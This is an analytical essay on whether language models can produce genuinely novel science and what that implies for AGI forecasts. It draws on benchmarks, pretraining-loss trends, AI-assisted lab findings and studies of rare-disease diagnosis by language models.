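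The test in which models had to devise methods without a list of options is more informative. GPT-5.4's designs scored only 3.3 out of 10 for resemblance to the approach that succeeded, up from 2.2 for GPT-4o, while its score for specific detail was more than double GPT-4o's. Some designs that differed from the successful approach might also have worked. But newer models have improved much more at describing a plausible experiment than at finding the one that succeeded, which is a problem for the scaling view when each experiment takes months.

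### Models that have never read Einstein

Forecasting tests use recent science, and a model may already know much of what led up to it. In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed training a model on what people knew in 1911 to see whether it could come up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. This would be close to a direct test of Zahavy's claim that language models can't make that kind of leap.

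Several people have started on smaller versions. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve an Einstein-style scientific breakthrough?"; Zhang Jiaxin, 2026) summarises a *Nature* article about them. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. He gave it descriptions of observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and Einstein's thought experiment about a physicist in an accelerating box. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. Mostly it failed, and its answers resembled the physics of the period without showing how the observations were connected.

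Hla gave the model the scene that Zahavy thinks models can't imagine, and it still couldn't work out the theory. This suggests the model was too weak for its failure to be strong evidence about imagination. One version of the model has 3.29 billion parameters, according to its model card, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*.

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a larger model, with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They hope to find out whether such models can arrive at later inventions, but their early tests are more modest. In one, they gave models trained on the old text a few short programs in Python, a language from the 1990s, and asked them to write others. The models solved a few of the problems when given 100 attempts at each. Every correct program was either a single line or a small change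 to an example, such as changing a plus sign to a minus to undo a simple cipher. Models of the same design trained on the modern web did far better, but the old-text models improved slowly as they grew. The old-text models therefore had a small success at a skill whose pretraining frequency was roughly zero.

The frequency is only roughly zero because later knowledge leaks in. Some documents carry the wrong date, and some old books have modern introductions and footnotes. Levine and colleagues filtered out anachronisms, but an earlier version of talkie could still name laws from Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the 13-billion-parameter version contained information about the United Nations and the postwar division of Germany. Modern transcription software sometimes inserts modern facts into old pages. The builders also used Claude models to train talkie to hold a conversation, which can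 introduce modern ideas. Hla's project had the same problem. Its standard base model "includes some post-1900 data", so he had to train a separate one without it. If such a model did produce relativity, researchers would first have to rule out a leak.

A failure would be just as hard to interpret. Levine and colleagues think they can collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Few people would expect that model to make a major discovery in physics, even with modern textbooks. Many of the scans are also poor, and a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learns only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. A cutoff of 1911 would leave even less text. A fair version of Hassabis's test would need a model as strong as today's but trained on a small fraction of the data, which current training methods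 can't produce.

### Accurate orbits and five wrong laws

Simulated physics avoids leaks because researchers control all of the model's training data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained over 99.99% of the variation in later positions, even for solar systems that weren't in the training data.

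They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, and used a separate program to find the formula that best fitted its predictions. The right answer was Newton's law, in which m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

The program found a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't include the distance. When the researchers trained a comparison model on the true masses, velocities and relative positions, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

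*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the failure to how the model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so the model had to learn from scratch which positions were close together, and never learned it well. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up.

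What the model learned then depended on how much of the orbit it could see. With the sun at the origin, a planet's next position r₊ follows approximately from its current position r and its previous one r₋:

r₊ ≈ 2r − r₋ − GM(Δt)² r / |r|³

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last is the pull of gravity over a time step Δt. A model given only two positions has to compute that pull, and Liu and colleagues could read the force from the network's internal activity almost perfectly. A model given 100 positions predicted better, but it represented the shape of the ellipse instead of the force, much as Kepler described orbits before Newton explained them.

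This supports part of Zahavy's argument, since training a model to predict more accurately led it away from the deeper theory. But the same kind of network could represent the force under a simple restriction, so the architecture wasn't the obstacle. People who already knew that two positions were enough chose the restriction, and they found the force in the network because they knew what to look for. Vafa and colleagues would add that a quantity's presence in a network doesn't prove the model will use it in new tasks.

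Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked on the original experiment, doesn't conclude that AI can't form concepts. Zhang reports that he regarded an AI model's disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture as real conceptual progress because the model introduced small new abstractions. Mullainathan wants researchers to judge scientific models by the simplicity and scope of their theories as well as by their predictions.

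### Findings that laboratories have confirmed

Fang and colleagues note that several AI systems have produced findings that held up in the laboratory. Unlike the materials in Uzunoglu and colleagues' test, these findings were not already in a public database. Three examples from 2025 show how much was new.

In February, Google introduced its AI co-scientist, a set of Gemini agents that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London asked it why certain virus-like pieces of DNA turn up in many species of bacteria. Its leading hypothesis was that these pieces of DNA use tails from several different viruses. The team had already found this in experiments but had not yet published it. Penadés later said that the parts of the answer were already in different published papers and that the system had put them together.

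In May, the research organisation FutureHouse described Robin, a system of agents that looked for a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin suggested helping cells at the back of the eye clear debris. People ran the experiments, and Robin used the first results to choose further drugs. One of them, the glaucoma drug ripasudil, worked well in cultured cells.

In October, Google and Yale presented C2S-Scale, a 27-billion-parameter language model trained on gene activity in individual cells. The researchers wanted a drug that would make tumours more visible to the immune system, but only where a weak immune signal was already present. The model simulated the effects of more than 4,000 drugs and identified silmitasertib as a candidate. In laboratory cells, silmitasertib combined with low-dose interferon increased the display of molecules that make cells visible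 to the immune system by about 50%.

People chose the question in all three cases, and the answers were new combinations, either of published clues that nobody had connected or of existing drugs with new roles. None of the answers needed a new concept, and results in bacteria or cultured cells are far from a treatment that helps patients. Still, a strong version of the ceiling view would not have predicted these results.

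These examples are less useful for choosing between the scaling and search views. Robin depended on feedback from an experiment that laboratories could repeat quickly, which fits the search view, while C2S-Scale did most of its work before any laboratory testing, which fits the scaling view better. The announcements concentrate on proposals that worked, so they can't show whether newer models have a higher success rate. To measure that, researchers would need several generations of models to propose drugs for the same disease, and a laboratory to test every proposal in the same way, including those that looked unpromising.

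## What the dispute implies for forecasts of general capability

Most forecasts of general capability take a trend, such as rising benchmark scores or the growing length of tasks models can finish, and extend it to human level. Whether that is reasonable depends on how the remaining tasks differ from those models can already do.

On the ceiling view, benchmark trends overstate progress towards generality. Benchmarks consist of tasks that people can write down and mark, and companies can train models on similar tasks, so scores can keep rising while performance on new kinds of work barely changes. On the scaling view, forecasters can extend the trends, because whatever helps with common tasks will later help with rare ones. The search view implies at least two trends, a fast one where a program can check results and a slow one where checking takes months or depends on opinion. A forecast that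 averages the two will underestimate progress in the first kind of work and overestimate it in the second.

Forecasts of slow AI progress have recently been inaccurate. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with what happened over 18 months. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it. Those who were too optimistic were mostly leaders of AI companies, and what they expected within six months took six to 18. Even Todd's own published extrapolations of existing trends were too low. These results are evidence against predictions that progress would have stalled by now, but weaker evidence against predictions that it will stall only when models need new concepts.

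### Why AI research matters most

A program can score the results of much AI research. A researcher who changes a training method can run it and see whether the model predicts text better or passes more tests. On the search view, AI research may therefore speed up even if biology doesn't.

Better models would then help the slower sciences too, because better proposals get more out of each slow, noisy experiment. So even if the search view is right, the slow trend could accelerate later, which makes the speed of AI research the most important unknown in many forecasts.

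Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which more capable models supply more research labour, this labour adds to the total research effort, and that effort produces more capable models. For progress to keep accelerating without more computers, each step must have a strong effect on the next. The effect of extra labour on total research effort is the most doubtful, because extra researchers are of little use if they have to wait for computers to run their experiments. Davidson, who was responding to METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic, thinks extra labour from AI has already roughly doubled the speed of progress. That would rule out the strongest form of the bottleneck objection, but a shortage of computing could still slow progress later.

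Some AI research also takes a lot of compute to check. Certain improvements to training help a lot in very large runs and hardly at all in small ones, so small experiments miss them. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Davidson describes a hypothetical method that multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in a small run and by 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. Davidson expects this dependence on scale to slow automated research only slightly, but that conclusion depends on a guess about how companies measure their own progress.

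### What OpenAI's agents finish without help

In November 2026 OpenAI estimated how often its coding agents completed research tasks without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures:

| Task | Period | Completed without help |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | March | 23% |
| | October | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | March | 13% |
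| | October | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | August to mid-October | 79% |
| Writing code that runs and serves models | August to mid-October | 25% |

The hours are estimates of human effort, and the percentages refer to tasks that researchers chose to hand over. OpenAI warns that those choices may have changed. The figures understate the improvement if researchers now delegate more ambitious work, and overstate it if they have learned what agents are good at. An earlier version of the analysis, in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which biases the sample towards work that is easy to check.

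The gap between 79% and 25% shows that ability is uneven but does not explain why. It does not clearly support the search view, because serving code is fairly easy to check, since an engineer can run it and time it. Serving code may be harder to write, or the standard for accepting it may be higher. The code may also depend on internal systems that hardly appear in public text, which would be a frequency effect.

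According to the September report, people still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text that agents produced, though this is a crude measure because a decision about what to study may take one sentence. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take up more of researchers' time and become the bottleneck.

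A simple formula shows how much that matters. If agents make a share s of the work k times faster, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If agents do 80% of the work ten times faster, research as a whole goes only 3.6 times faster. Even if that 80% took no time, research would go five times faster. Larger gains require automating the remaining 20%, which at OpenAI includes choosing what to work on.

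### Choosing experiments and choosing problems

Researchers call the ability to make such choices well "research taste". Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured the part that concerns experiments. They wrote eight new AI research problems, such as selecting pretraining data. The model under test described each experiment in words, and a fixed coding agent ran it on a single chip and reported back. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of chip time. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent under the same limits, and took the best human attempt on each problem as the baseline. Their main measure is

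compute multiplier = computing the expert needed to reach a score / computing the model needed to reach it

Claude Opus 5.5 had the best multiplier, 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost. Among the leading models, the multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and about every three months after that, a rate that would produce a sixteenfold rise in a year.

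The quality of the models' final results shows no such acceleration. Measured against the experts' results, it doubled every 14.6 months throughout, which is about a 1.8-fold increase each year. So newer models are reaching good results much sooner, but their best results aren't improving any faster than before. The first trend is useful for forecasting the cost of routine research, while the second seems more relevant to forecasting discoveries that experts wouldn't have made.

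Jaffe and Sherburn substituted their multiplier into the existing AI Futures Model. The probability that better research taste alone would set off runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this substitution naive. It assumes that the three-month doubling continues and that taste on their eight problems matches taste in frontier research. But they deliberately chose problems with quick feedback and easily verified results, and the models did not have to find the problems themselves. On the search view, models should do best under those conditions.

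Models do much worse at judging which research is worth starting. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose between paired AI safety proposals where experienced researchers clearly preferred one. They estimate that other researchers would agree with those preferences 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model, agreed 60% of the time, while Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were close to chance despite being among the leaders on general agent tests. We would expect this kind of gap if the ceiling view is right.

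However, the test has only 92 pairs, so each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, and 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. Fable 5 also reached 69% on a set of 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. The scores measure agreement with researchers, whose judgments are untested because nobody carried out the proposals.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) has far more data but a similar weakness. It compares over 90,000 AI proposals with the papers that human researchers in the same fields went on to publish. The proposals matched the human papers much less closely than those papers match one another. The agents were better at finding the directions a field would take than at turning them into the concrete approaches it would pursue. If nobody published a proposed idea, this test can't show whether it was a bad idea or a good one that everyone missed.

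On tasks scored by hidden tests, the leading models now often beat experts. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026) describes 100 scientific coding tasks in which agents had up to 12 hours to improve a working program. Opus 5.5 beat the expert solution on 86.

Together, these results fit the search view best, but they don't rule out the scaling view. Judgement that is hard to check may simply improve later, and Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap. Researchers could test this by checking whether scores on both kinds of task rise from one generation of models to the next.

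### Whether average loss can fall while rare cases lag

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published a different kind of trend. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, which is training a model to predict a very large body of data. The usual measure of success at this is the pretraining loss:

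L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(token | earlier tokens)

Here p is the probability the model assigned to the actual next token, and the sum runs over all N tokens in a text the model hasn't trained on. A lower loss means better prediction. Perplexity is e^L, the same measure on another scale.

OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR's Cotra and Denain calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

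For someone who holds the scaling view, this looks like a reason to bring forecasts forward. But the figure is an average, and an average can hide what happens to rare material. Suppose that 1% of the text consists of rare passages:

| | Loss on common passages | Loss on rare passages | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.50 | 3.00 | 0.525 |
| Only common passages improve | 0.40 | 3.00 | 0.426 |
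| Only rare passages improve | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.515 |

In the second row, the average loss falls by nearly a fifth although the model has learned nothing about the rare passages. In the third row, the model typically gives the right token in rare passages 2.7 times as much probability as before, but the average loss hardly changes. So the average loss can fall while rare cases lag, and it can also hide a large improvement on them.

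We don't know which of these happened in 2026. If Branwen is right about where a model's remaining errors lie, performance on rare cases probably improved. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing the loss separately for common and rare material.

OpenAI's sample is small and consists of code from a single company. *PALOMA* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) warns against assuming that perplexity on one kind of text carries over to others. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026).

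Figures from a second company make it less likely that the effect is purely an artefact. Anthropic published its loss curve on 4 December, and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) ("Anthropic makes a rare disclosure of its loss curve, revealing three generations of powerful internal models") describes a large drop for an unreleased model from November. That model also scored well above Fable 5.2 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability.

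### From loss to capability

Even if the loss did fall that fast, capability would not necessarily rise as quickly. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that they scored 127 and 149 on a measure of general capability. The loss of OpenAI's models barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while the models improved greatly.

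In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress doesn't come from lower loss. Open reasoning models with equal perplexity improved over time about half as fast as the best open models did overall (52%, 95% interval 35–75%). Ivanov isn't sure this holds for the leading closed models.

The reverse also seems to have happened in 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster but two broad capability indices showed no matching change. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) ("METR suggests an explanation for the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and the capability measures") reports METR's hypothesis that models differ in how well they use long outputs. Loss measures single predictions, whereas a model taking a capability test can write thousands of tokens of reasoning before answering.

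Small changes in loss can also have large effects. Du (2024) found that models did no better than guessing on certain tasks until their loss fell below a threshold. Forecasters therefore can't use a smooth loss curve to predict when a particular ability will appear unless they already know its threshold.

A forecaster also needs to know whether the faster decline will last. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that it happened because OpenAI, after failing to scale up pretraining for about two years, solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research all at once, with plenty of spare computing power. If so, the steep part of the curve is mostly catching up. The two rates that Cotra and Denain calculated average roughly 0.05 a year from late 2022 to November 2026, about double the old rate but only a third of the new one. On this reading, extending the steep line into 2027 would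 be a mistake.

The same question applies to capability indices. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index, which combines many benchmarks, began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, argues that this was mostly a speed-up at OpenAI, and that Anthropic had one of similar size in late 2025. Many people attribute Anthropic's speed-up to AI agents that help with research. But if each company sped up once, after adopting large-scale reasoning training, neither change is evidence of a loop in which AI keeps accelerating its own development.

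The figures can't yet distinguish between these explanations, since both imply fast progress in 2026. Their predictions differ for 2027, when progress would continue at a faster but steady rate after a one-time speed-up, but would keep accelerating under a feedback loop.

### What the published forecasts assume about novelty

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, puts the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026) reports that this estimate is provisional. By "minimal AGI", Legg means an agent that can do the cognitive things people can typically do. Such an agent would have to cope with rare variants and new combinations, but would not have to produce new concepts.

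Hassabis's forecast gives a similar date but sets a higher standard, which would take much more progress to meet. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he expects AGI, meaning human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, in two to three years. If that includes passing his 1911 test, his forecast assumes that models will soon make conceptual leaps as well as combine existing ideas.

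OpenAI's goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028 assumes that combining existing concepts in new ways is enough in a field where experiments can be scored quickly. A limit on AI's ability to form new concepts might not stop OpenAI from reaching that goal.

The sceptics also disagree with one another. The Decoder reports that a growing number of AI researchers consider the language-model approach a dead end and want new architectures. If they mean that such models will never do most intellectual work, they have to explain why performance will collapse on ordinary new combinations, and the AI proofs are strong evidence against such a collapse. If they mean that models won't invent theories as Einstein did, they could be right and Legg could still win his bet. Zahavy makes this second kind of argument. Marcus expects the best results where answers can be verified, which is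 close to the search view. gw and nostalgebraist dispute how long the acceleration will last, not whether models can handle novelty, so their doubts are more a reason to push back Legg's date than to reject his forecast.

### A worked update

Bayes' rule shows how evidence should shift someone who is undecided between the three views. For each view, they estimate how likely the evidence would be if the view were true, multiply that by the view's current probability, and rescale the results to add up to 100%. The likelihoods below are illustrative assumptions.

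| | Ceiling | Scaling | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Likelihood of major AI proofs by now | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Probability after the proofs | 2% | 45% | 54% |
| Likelihood of no comparable new theory in empirical science | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Probability after both | 3% | 26% | 71% |

The proofs nearly rule out the ceiling view, because they would have been very unlikely if AI faced a general limit on novelty. They barely help distinguish between the other two views, but the lack of a comparable theory in the laboratory sciences favors the view that slow and costly checking holds those sciences back. A general improvement in models should have reached them too.

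The strongest models are only months old, which may be too little time to have tested any new theory, but this applies to every view. If all three likelihoods in the fourth row were 0.9, the probabilities would stay at 2%, 45% and 54%, and search would still lead. For scaling to overtake search, its likelihood in that row would have to rise from 0.3 to above 0.84 while the likelihood for search stayed at 0.7. The absence of a new theory would then be less surprising on the scaling view than on the search view, which seems backwards.

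New evidence could reverse the order more easily. If AI produced a comparable theory, the likelihoods in the fourth row would become 0.1, 0.7 and 0.3, and scaling would lead 66% to 34%.

The ceiling view can also regain probability if its supporters narrow it. If it rules out only new concepts, so that the proofs had a likelihood of 0.5 under it, its final probability would be 44%, compared with 41% for the search view and 15% for the scaling view. But a version that allows deep new combinations no longer implies that progress will stall before models can do most human work. It is also compatible with the search view, while the calculation treats the views as mutually exclusive. Supporters who narrowed the view only after seeing the proofs should give it a prior probability of less than a third.

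A forecast changes less than these probabilities do. Suppose someone puts the chance of Legg's minimal AGI by the end of 2030 at 5% under the ceiling view, 70% under the scaling view and 40% under the search view. Their overall forecast starts at 38%, rises to 53% after the proofs and falls to 47% after the second piece of evidence. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 70% and 40% estimates, which depend on how fast AI research progresses.

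### What should lengthen or shorten a forecast

Forecasts of the time until general capability should shorten the most if a theory produced mainly by AI correctly predicts new experimental results in an empirical science. Such a theory would make the scaling view more probable and satisfy the stricter definitions of general capability. Several such theories would be better evidence than one, which might be a lucky guess.

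Forecasts should also get shorter if models start to catch up on work that is hard to check. One sign would be that models agree with expert researchers about which projects to start as much as the experts agree with one another, and that the projects the models prefer produce good results when people carry them out. Another would be an acceleration in final TasteVal scores, not just in the speed of reaching them. At OpenAI, the most informative figure would be the success rate on a fixed set of long tasks, including some where the agent has to choose the problem, because researchers couldn't raise it by delegating different work.

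Changes in pretraining loss over the next year or so matter more for these forecasts than last year's changes. If the loss keeps falling by about 0.15 a year through 2027, the catching-up explanation will look wrong and forecast dates should move earlier. If the loss flattens, they should move later. They should also move later if separate figures show that nearly all of the improvement came from common material, or if agents complete more and more research tasks while models improve no faster. That last result would suggest that computing power or human decisions had become the bottleneck.

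Another near-perfect score on a benchmark that a program can grade should change a forecast very little, because people who hold any of the three views would expect it.

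## Errors in rare, high-stakes situations

A system that searches for proofs can discard its failed attempts, so a frequency effect only makes discovery take more resources. In a system that diagnoses patients, where errors can't be discarded, the same effect could do serious harm even if average accuracy is high. This is a concern about a model's competence in unusual cases, which is separate from whether it still acts on its values in them.

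### Mistaking a rare case for a common one

The typical error occurs when a rare case looks like a common one and the model gives the answer that suits the common one. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the example of someone who wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, which people usually do for such a short distance, but the car has to be at the car wash to be cleaned.

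Favouring the common answer can be correct. By Bayes' rule, a diagnosis should depend on both how common each disease is and how well it fits the evidence. Suppose one disease is 1,000 times as common as another, and a patient's symptoms fit the rare one 50 times better. The common disease is still 20 times as likely, so a doctor who names it is reasoning well. If a test result raises that factor of 50 to 10,000, the rare disease becomes ten times as likely as the common one, and keeping the original diagnosis would be an error.

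Pretraining can encourage this mistake. Badhe and colleagues point out that a model can often reduce its prediction error on rare facts by guessing something generic, such as that a person born in 18th-century France was a peasant.

Hu and colleagues tested whether models make such errors even when they know the relevant facts. They wrote 2,925 descriptions that each fitted two similar scientists, then added to each a fact that ruled out one of the two. For example, a description might fit both Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi until it adds that the physicist did not formulate special relativity. Models had to choose between the two names without looking anything up. They also answered two separate questions that checked whether they knew the deciding facts.

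| Model | Wrong, less thinking (%) | Wrong, more thinking (%) | Share of errors where the model knew both facts (%, less / more thinking) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2 | 10.6 | 55 / 45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9 | 6.2 | 61 / 36 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8 | 10.3 | 58 / 53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5 | 3.1 | 78 / 80 |

Gemini helped to write the questions, so its low error rate may not be comparable with the other models' rates. When the researchers put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, six of the eight set-ups made no errors and the worst got 3.4% wrong. The models could compare the scientists, but without the profiles they often failed to recall the right fact.

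A second set of 500 questions stated the deciding fact in the prompt, so errors were less likely to come from missing knowledge. In one question, payroll only scans receipts, while the toll agency requires the original for a refund. A model recommended giving payroll the original. Error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. The questions were designed to elicit errors, so these rates don't show how often such errors occur in ordinary use.

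It is less certain that training frequency causes the errors. Hu and colleagues prove that the model favors the more frequent association under certain assumptions, but one of these is that the rest of the prompt doesn't change the relative plausibility of the two candidates. This means assuming that the model ignores how well the evidence fits each candidate, which is much of what needs explaining. They also didn't measure how often the associations occur in training data, and the results for fame, the obvious proxy, were the opposite of what a frequency effect would predict. GPT-5.2 with more thinking made errors on 8.2% of questions when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two, and on 13.5% otherwise. They suspect that links between particular people and particular awards, jobs or fields matter more than fame. Models may also know more about famous scientists, which makes those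 scientists easier to rule out.

Newer models seem to give familiar but wrong answers less often. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) tests 13 models on 52 standard engineering problems and 25 harder ones that span several physical regimes, where a familiar textbook method can give the wrong answer. Eleven models solved at least 45 of the standard problems. On the harder problems, scores ranged from 0 to 25. Seven models solved at least 22, while a middle group that included Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 solved 13 to 19, and most of that group's wrong answers were recognisable textbook shortcuts. Scores on the standard problems would have given little indication of this difference.

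### Diagnosing rare diseases

Medicine offers the best data on rare cases where mistakes can do serious harm. Doctors also get little exposure to such cases. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* notes that most may see only a few cases of a given rare disease in their careers. Models may have an advantage, because medical journals publish unusual cases far more readily than ordinary ones, so a disease that is rare in clinics can be fairly common in text.

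Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases*, combined 15 studies covering 39,529 cases. On average, the systems named the right disease first 43% of the time. The researchers also worked out how many of the diseases in several test collections affect fewer than one person in a million:

| Test collection | Diseases affecting fewer than 1 in a million (%) | Right first diagnosis, best models without added tools (%) |
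|---|---|---|
| Chinese Rare Disease List | 1.7 | 64.5 |
| RareBench | 29.3 | 32–46 |
| MAC Medline | 30.1 | 16–20 |
| Phenopacket Store | 52.8 | 20–24 |

Accuracy is lower on datasets where more of the diseases are extremely rare, but rarity can't be the only reason. RareBench and MAC Medline have almost the same share of extremely rare diseases, yet models are about twice as accurate on RareBench. One difference is that parts of RareBench include many cases of the same disease, while MAC Medline has one case of each.

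Results from a model called MINT are more direct evidence that training exposure matters. MINT named the right disease first in 47.6% of cases when the disease had appeared in its fine-tuning data, and in 7.0% when it hadn't. A comparison system that could look up information reached 13.8% on the unseen diseases. MINT's gap between seen and unseen diseases may be partly because the seen ones were easier to recognise.

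Systems with retrieval, multi-step agents or fine-tuning averaged 52.5%, compared with 35.4% for models alone. Nguyen and colleagues rated every result at high risk of bias, mostly because the models might have seen the published cases during training, which would make the scores too high. Most of the models were from the GPT-4 era.

### Looking up what the model doesn't know

The best-known system of this kind is DeepRare, which Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe in *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning*. A language model coordinates over 40 tools, which extract the patient's symptoms, search the literature, find similar cases and analyse genetic data. The model proposes diagnoses, searches for evidence for and against them, and starts again if the evidence supports none of them.

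*An agentic system for rare disease diagnosis with traceable reasoning* (2026 *Nature* version) reports that DeepRare ranked the correct disease first in 57% of cases when given a list of symptoms, about 24 percentage points above the next best method. When also given genetic data, it reached 69%, compared with 56% for Exomiser, a specialised program that many diagnostic laboratories use.

DeepRare's accuracy depended heavily on where the cases came from. It was right on 73% of one set of curated case reports but only 29% of rare-disease cases from a Boston hospital's records. The best rival method plotted alongside it reached 42% and 20%, respectively. Published cases tend to be typical and well documented, while hospital notes are messier, so the lower figures are probably a better guide to clinical use.

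The researchers also report 100% accuracy on 1,013 of 2,919 diseases, but this is weaker evidence of reliability than it may seem, because there were only about two cases per disease on average. A system that got a random half of its cases right would score 100% on about half of the diseases with one case and about a quarter of those with two.

Looking things up works, but so does using a program such as Exomiser, which draws on a structured database of diseases and their symptoms. In *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*, Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2026) gave Exomiser and seven language models the same 5,213 genetic cases, without genetic data. Exomiser ranked the right disease first in 35.5% of cases, compared with 23.6% for o1-preview, the best of the language models.

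Better reasoning helps too. In *DxDirector*, GPT-4o got 24% of 22,901 rare-disease cases right, and the reasoning model o3-mini got 33%. More recent models have done much better on an easier test. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each diagnosed 36 of 40 diseases correctly without added tools. The diseases came from a Chinese national list that includes very few extremely rare ones.

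### How doctors compare

In three studies, doctors and AI systems diagnosed the same cases:

| Cases | AI system | Right first diagnosis (%) | Doctors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82 hormonal disorders | PULSE, with literature search | 57.3 | 65.9 (one senior specialist), 34.6 (junior specialists), 23.4 (residents) |
| 163 complex rare diseases | DeepRare | 64.4 | 54.6 (five doctors with over ten years' experience) |
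| Rare diseases from five hospital departments | PhenoBrain, a specialised program | 49.3 | 40.7 alone, 44.7 with outside help |
| | ChatGPT | 24.0 | |

The DeepRare figures come from ICT Health's *DeepRare AI outperforms physicians in rare disease diagnosis*, and the PhenoBrain figures from *A phenotype-based AI pipeline outperforms human experts in differentially diagnosing rare diseases*. Specialised systems beat most of the doctors in all three studies, while an early version of ChatGPT on its own did much worse.

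The PULSE study, *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026), also compared accuracy across three groups of cases sorted by how common the disease was. Diseases in the rarest group had an incidence below 1 in 100,000. Junior specialists' odds of a correct diagnosis were multiplied by 0.69 with each step to a rarer group, and they were right 25.6% of the time in the rarest group. PULSE's odds were multiplied by 0.78 per step, but this decline was not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that PULSE was stable across the groups.

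That conclusion is too strong, because PULSE's 0.78 is close to the doctors' 0.69. At 0.78 per step, a system that was right 60% of the time in the most common group would be right 48% of the time in the rarest. The doctors' decline was statistically significant partly because the researchers pooled the answers of five specialists, which provided five times as much data. PULSE's reported p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.45 to 1.35, so its accuracy could have declined more steeply than the doctors' or not at all. Better evidence for PULSE is that it was more accurate than the junior specialists overall and considered a wider range of diseases, 270 across the cases compared with about 198.

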